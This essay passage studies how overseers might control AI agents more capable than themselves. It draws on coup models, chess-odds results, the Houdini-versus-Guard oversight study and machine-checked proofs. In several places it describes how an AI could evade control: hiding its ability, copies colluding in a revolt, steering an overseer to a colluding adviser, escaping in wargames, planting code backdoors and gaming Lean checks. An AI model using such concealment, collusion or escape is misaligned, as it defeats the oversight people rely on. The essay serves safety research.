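Suppose the general's strength is 4, the guards' strength is 1 and the enemy's is 4. He has an 80% chance of beating the guards and a 50% chance of beating the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev's illustrative values are 1 for ruling the country, 0.25 for his present privileges and 0.3 for the cost of a coup. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.10, to him. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13, so he stays loyal. If he were twice as skilled, a coup would be worth about 0.29 and loyalty only 0.17. The ruler could make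 him loyal again by halving the general's resources.

In this model, the ruler does best to hire the ablest general available and limit his resources if necessary. No coup happens as long as she knows how serious the foreign threat is. This supports the idea that overseers can use a superior agent safely by limiting its resources. However, a general with limited resources may be too weak to defeat the enemy.

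The enemy also helps to keep the general loyal, because he would have to face it after a coup. In the original example, he would prefer a coup if the enemy's strength fell from 4 to 1. The soldiers who overthrew Mali's government in 2012 still had to fight the Tuareg rebellion it had faced. Similarly, an AI system might hesitate to revolt if it would then face powerful rivals.

Coups can occur again in the model when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler overestimates the threat and pays for a large army, the general may use it against her. McMahon and Slantchev discuss studies that found coups less likely during wars and crises, and suggest that rulers and generals disagree less about the danger at those times.

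Even so, the ruler in the model always knows how able her general is. An AI agent might hide its ability, and an overseer who thought its strength was 4 when it was 8 would give it too many resources. Knowing the danger is not always enough. Milton Obote, the president of Uganda, came to fear General Idi Amin's cunning and demoted him, but Amin overthrew him in 1971 while Obote was abroad.

An army can also betray a ruler without attacking. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers may fail to defend a dictator against an uprising, and that able armies often survive the change of regime. An AI system that guards a company's network could likewise let another agent break in. It would have reason to do so only if it expected to do well afterwards, but overseers who looked only for signs of revolt would miss this kind of betrayal.

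Armies differ from AI agents in ways that make armies easier to govern. A general plotting a coup has to recruit colonels, any of whom may report the plot, and many soldiers believe that elected politicians should be in charge. Copies of one AI model might find it much easier to agree on a plan. And if armies obey partly because officers believe they should, then civilian control depends on shared aims as well as incentives.

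### Hinton and LeCun on control by the less intelligent

An army is stronger than its government but not necessarily more intelligent. The deep learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether a less intelligent party can direct a more intelligent one.

Hinton said in 2023 that there are very few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He often gives the example of a baby controlling its mother, because evolution has made it hard for her to ignore its crying. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts.

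LeCun replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that the cleverest people are often not the ones in charge. He compares using superintelligent AI to managing a staff smarter than oneself, which many lab heads do happily. Carlier and Davidson quote his view that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". LeCun also described Hinton's idea of maternal instincts for AI as a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal to build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy.

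LeCun's laboratory is a good counterexample to the claim that cleverer people always take over. But a brilliant researcher there lives under the same laws as the director, needs a salary, and couldn't defeat the police, so Hart's approximate equality still holds between them. We can't infer from this example that the director would remain in charge of staff who could escape all those constraints.

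The baby has no bargaining power, so its safety depends entirely on what its mother wants. LeCun's guardrails also work by shaping what the AI pursues. Although the two men disagree about the danger, both propose kinds of alignment, and neither expects a much more intelligent AI to obey people because of a bargain.

### Law among AI systems

Hobbes's weak person can find safety in "confederacy with others", and the strongest allies against an AI system would be other AI systems. In 2023 the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed in *WIRED* that AI systems should have separate, registered identities and compete to expose one another's misconduct. Drexler's arguments against collusion among varied systems support a similar arrangement. A reader's comment under Hanson's 2009 post argues that societies restrained powerful elites by making them compete, and might restrain AI the same way if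 there are many rival systems.

Suppose an agent can't revolt without nine others learning of the plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance is 80%. Any of the ten might be able to out-plan people, but people would be much safer if the agents differed enough to decide independently.

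The agents that resisted the Hugging Face attack failed to stop it, but their failure is weak evidence about rival systems because one model was responsible for most of the attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reply that AI systems could keep law among themselves and exclude humans from it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes the same objection. It challenges the condition in Hanson's argument that one law protects everybody. AI systems might need property rights and courts to deal with one another, but that doesn't mean they would need to recognise ours.

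Strong groups have upheld property rights among themselves while denying them to the people they excluded. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners could buy and sell it under ordinary property law. That same year, the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the seizures continued, and federal troops expelled most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838.

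The best answer to Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes is that denying humans the law's protection would set a precedent that could endanger AI systems too. They would differ in ability, and a weaker one that helped to rob humans might worry that it would be next. Today's workers could vote to seize pensioners' savings, but they rarely try, partly because the same banks and courts protect everyone's money. Similarly, if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, it would be harder to take one group's property without disrupting the other's.

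This gives AI systems some reason to respect human property, but less than workers have to respect pensions, because workers expect to grow old and no AI system expects to become human. The line between humans and AI systems is also easy to see, so the AI systems could agree to rob only humans without much doubt among themselves about who was safe.

Rivalry could be dangerous even without such an agreement. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or AI system being the cause. AI systems that watch one another for signs of a plot might not prevent this, because there might be no plot to find.

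People would be safer if some of the ten reliably took their side. The purchasing manager could then ask one of them to argue against her agent's plan, or to testify about what the agent had done. But she would have to know which one to ask, and an agent that was a good enough strategist would have reason to steer her to the wrong one.

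## How much difference in skill restrictions and checking can offset

An agent far better at strategy than the purchasing manager might steer her to the wrong adviser. One that was only slightly better would probably fail, because she controls the budget, can take her time, and can easily check some of the agent's work. So the furniture maker may not need to deny that its agent plans better than she does, as long as these advantages can make up for the difference. Chess provides the most precise measurements of how large a difference in skill a weaker side can make up.

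### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. Strong club players have ratings of around 2,000, and most grandmasters have about 2,500. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is D points weaker than her opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

per game. That is 0.5 for equal players, 0.24 for a player 200 points behind and 0.09 for one 400 points behind. Rating lists put the best chess programs at about 3,600, although programs earn those ratings mostly by playing one another, so the comparison with people is rough. A master with a rating of 2,400 would score about one point in 1,000 games against such a program.

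Strong chess players have long given weaker ones "odds" by starting without a piece. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played a version of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that started without a rook against most of them. The people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. In 31 games at rook odds, the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Counting draws as half, it scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which by the formula corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so without its rook the engine played at a level of about 2,321.

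Leela Chess Zero estimates that a slow game at rook odds is fair for a person rated about 2,400, and that one at knight odds is fair for a person rated about 2,600. An extra rook therefore makes up for a rating gap of very roughly 1,200 points, and an extra knight for about 1,000. A master rated 2,400 who would score one point in 1,000 games without odds can expect to score 500 with an extra rook.

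Time to think matters even more than the choice of piece. In blitz games, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, the same engine gave a rook to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and still won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. This put it nearly 600 points above its level in slow games, so extra time helped people about three times as much as getting an extra rook instead of an extra knight. The scores in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) imply that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, playing with an extra knight, won none of ten blitz games but lost none of four slower ones.

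In fast games, even a queen handicap may not offset an engine's greater skill. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz contest in which the engine gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only one player, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

If overseeing an agent is anything like this, holding each order for two days might protect the furniture maker more than lowering the spending limit would. Unlike extra thinking time in chess, though, the wait would delay the timber and could hold up the factory.

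A handicap can also stop being enough. In three matches at knight odds, an earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, scored only a third of the points against grandmasters. Leela's developers then trained a network for knight odds, and it scored five sixths of the points against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is a piece down it plays cautiously and loses slowly. The specialised network allows for human mistakes and chooses objectively worse moves that people tend to answer badly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but a player who spots the other's habits will win more often. A company that had measured its agent's advantage over the manager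 would need to measure it again after the agent learned her habits.

An overseer is in some ways less safe than the weaker player in a chess game. The player sees the whole board and knows that the engine is trying to beat her, and the engine can't persuade the arbiter to return the rook it gave up as a handicap. But an AI agent can hide its actions and use a little access to get more.

In other ways, chess makes the weaker side look worse off than a human overseeing an AI agent would be. The player has to win, and in Jerusalem nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine. An overseer usually only has to prevent certain outcomes. She can also consult software, ask a colleague, change the rules, or stop the agent when she no longer understands what it is doing.

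### Guards and Houdinis

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied Elo ratings to oversight. In each game, one language model, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight, and another, the Guard, tries to stop it. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play and rated each model separately in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

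They expected ability to matter only within a range. A model that is too weak can't play at all, and above some level extra ability brings no benefit. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. Above some level, extra ability likewise brings no benefit against the bank's payment limit.

Engels and colleagues estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points more able:

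| Game | The Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but it hardly helps at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other figures are close to the 9% that a chess player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect. That may be a coincidence, because the gap here is in general ability rather than in skill at the particular game.

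These estimates already allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose a Guard wins half the time against a Houdini 400 points more able, and the final system is 800 points more able than the trusted model. Overseeing it in one step would succeed 9% of the time. Two steps of 400 points would each succeed half the time, so the whole chain would succeed 25% of the time. Four steps of 200 points would raise this to 33%, but eight steps of 100 points would lower it to 27%, because the chain fails if any step fails.

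Engels and colleagues point out that if overseers have to repeat the exercise and can't recover from a failure, their chance of keeping control shrinks with each round. Overseers who succeed in 99% of rounds have only an even chance of getting through 69 of them.

Extra ability helped different sides in different games. In Debate, it made the judges better but didn't make the debaters more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mostly because more capable models more often wrote faults that worked, rather than because they hid them better. In Wargames, the closest of the four to a contest of strategy, more capable models playing Houdini, the AI trying to escape, succeeded no more often than weaker ones. But a third language model narrated the game and decided whether Houdini had escaped, so the results may partly reflect that model's standard of plausibility.

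All the Houdinis were acting a part they had been given, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact percentages are poor guides to what would happen with a real agent in late 2026. The differences between the games are probably more reliable, and they suggest that a company can help its overseers considerably by choosing what kind of contest they have to win.

Later studies point to causes of failure other than a gap in ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task where a perfect monitor would have scored 100% and guessing would have scored 50%. The models averaged 61%, and the more capable ones did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong pattern. Once told exactly what to compare, the models scored almost 100%, and a 20-line program could have done the same. Monitors that miss something may therefore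 not know where to look, which is easy to fix once somebody knows. But an agent that out-plans its overseers would try to misbehave in a way that nobody had told the monitor about.

Human reviewers also tire as they handle more cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled this effect and found that fewer dangerous actions got through when software referred only some actions to a person than when it referred them all. Using a stronger model to sort the actions helped only modestly.

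### Checking what one could not have found

Overseers can also make up for a much larger gap in skill because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. It takes a while to work out by hand which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. Anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it in a minute, however clever or dishonest the person who found them was.

Computer scientists extended this idea in the 1980s with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger prover. Suppose the agent says that two boards in the warehouse are different kinds of oak, but they look identical to the manager. She hides them from its camera, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the agent which is which. If she repeats this 20 times, an agent that can't tell the boards apart has less than a one in a million chance of guessing correctly every time. So if it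 gets them all right, she can be confident that the boards differ, even though she can't see how.

The method works for much harder questions. Around 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify answers it could never work out itself, such as which side would win from a position on an enormous chessboard, if the rules limit the number of moves. The checker asks the prover, which supplied the answer, for some supporting calculations and then asks random questions about them. A prover that has lied must almost always keep lying to stay consistent, until it gives an answer simple enough for the checker to test. Intelligence doesn't help the prover get away with the lie, because it can't predict the questions.

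Shamir's prover has unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that *Doubly-efficient debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses competing AI systems to get similar guarantees when the provers' power is also limited. Debate can still fail when one side makes an "obfuscated argument", which is so long and tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake in it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later work on when debate still gives the right answer.

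A mathematical result from 2026 shows how easy checking can help people trust what AI agents produce. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. The agents took 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Lean is a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, so mathematicians can trust the result without reading any of the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on the problem.

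The same is true of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of Lean (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Checking on this scale used to take far too much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 working years. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that putting OpenAI's 166-page paper into checkable form would once have taken people 132,800 hours.

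So people can rely on work by a system that is far better at it than they are, and even by one they don't trust, but they still have to make sure that Lean is checking the right thing. The mathematician and AI researcher Jason Rute warned that an AI could make a proof look believable by slipping in a contradictory assumption before the theorem, or by exploiting a flaw in Lean itself, though he added that this had been rare (Rute, 2025). Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects AI systems trained by trial and error to exploit every shortcut. His slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describe a tool called Comparator, which checks whether a submitted proof answers the original challenge.

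A Lean check also applies only to the version of a proof written in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that AI systems can change a proof's meaning when they translate it from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and that OpenAI's written argument doesn't match its Lean version. The Lean proof can be correct even if the written argument isn't, so a reader who trusts the written argument because Lean checked "the proof" is relying on a check of a different argument.

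Even a correct proof of the official statement can miss what people wanted to know. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's agents used a very contrived one. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that most experts had wanted to know whether the equations blow up without one. Mathematicians saw the difference at once, and in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved blow-up with no outside force, a result announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). A purchasing manager might take much longer to notice that an agent had followed the letter of her instructions without doing what she wanted.

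Cook points out that formal proofs can also cover security policies and liability caps in contracts written as code. The furniture maker could ask a very capable AI to write the software that enforces the $50,000 limit, and accept the software only with a machine-checked proof that no sequence of orders can exceed the limit. As AI gets better at writing such proofs, this kind of permission should get stronger and easier to set up.

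### Strategic advice

Most strategic advice has nothing like Lean to check it. Suppose the agent recommends buying all the company's oak from one supplier for two years. The manager can check the quoted price and the supplier's delivery record. But whether the contract is a good idea depends on what timber will cost next year and on how other suppliers react. Even after two years she will know only part of the answer, because she won't see how the alternatives would have turned out.

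Chess shows which of a stronger planner's claims a person can check. If an engine reports a forced checkmate in three moves, a decent player can work through the replies and confirm it. If it recommends giving up a bishop for pressure that will pay off 30 moves later, she more or less has to trust it. In principle, an interactive proof could let her check even that, because the rules of chess are complete. The same method would not work for plans in the timber trade, because nobody can write down complete rules for a business in which a supplier may go bankrupt or a government may impose a tariff.

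A track record doesn't help much either when decisions are rare. The manager would need about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, at the usual standard of statistical evidence. If she makes four big decisions a year, that would take nearly 40 years. And an adviser that meant to deceive her could give honest advice until the decision it cared about.

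She can still make advice easier to check by asking for the reasons as separate claims about prices, stocks and delivery times, and looking up a random sample. She could insist on a clause that lets the company leave the contract after six months, so that she finds out sooner and loses less if the advice was bad. She could also turn down any plan she can't judge, which would protect the company but waste much of the agent's skill. The more the agent's advantage comes from seeing things she can't, the more of its good advice she would have to refuse.

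### Help from another AI

A good AI assistant could do more for the manager than any of this. Suppose the agent has a 1,000-point advantage over her in a contest of concealment and detection, and her budget limit, waiting period and audits are worth 600 points to her. She would still be 400 points behind and win about 9% of the time. If an assistant brings her to within 200 points of the agent, the same controls put her 400 points ahead, and she would win about 91% of the time. Nobody has measured what a waiting period is worth in points, and the effects of real controls won't simply add up like this. But the example shows why the assistant doesn't have to match the agent, as long as the manager keeps her other advantages.

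An AI helper has to work in its user's interest, since a chess player whose engine secretly recommended losing moves would do better to ignore it. The user also has to make good use of the help, which the doctors with GPT-4 mostly did not do.

Asking two assistants helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models a judge who is weaker than the AI consultants it hears, and assumes that when two consultants agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer. This is a realistic way for a busy manager to behave. It protects her from an error that only one of them makes, but not if both make the same error or are working together.

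A weaker assistant that she has good reason to trust may therefore be more useful to her than a stronger one from the agent's developer. How much weaker it can be depends on the job. According to *The Oversight Game*, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that weak language models could usefully judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability grew too large. For a job such as checking a Lean proof, the assistant can be a simple program with no intelligence, but to judge the two-year oak contract, it would probably have to be nearly as good a strategist as the agent.

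The manager could test an assistant by planting a few fake cases of fraud in the purchasing records each month and counting how many it reports. This would soon expose an assistant that was careless or not clever enough. But an assistant that was working with the agent, and could tell the planted cases from real ones, might report every planted case and none of the agent's own frauds.
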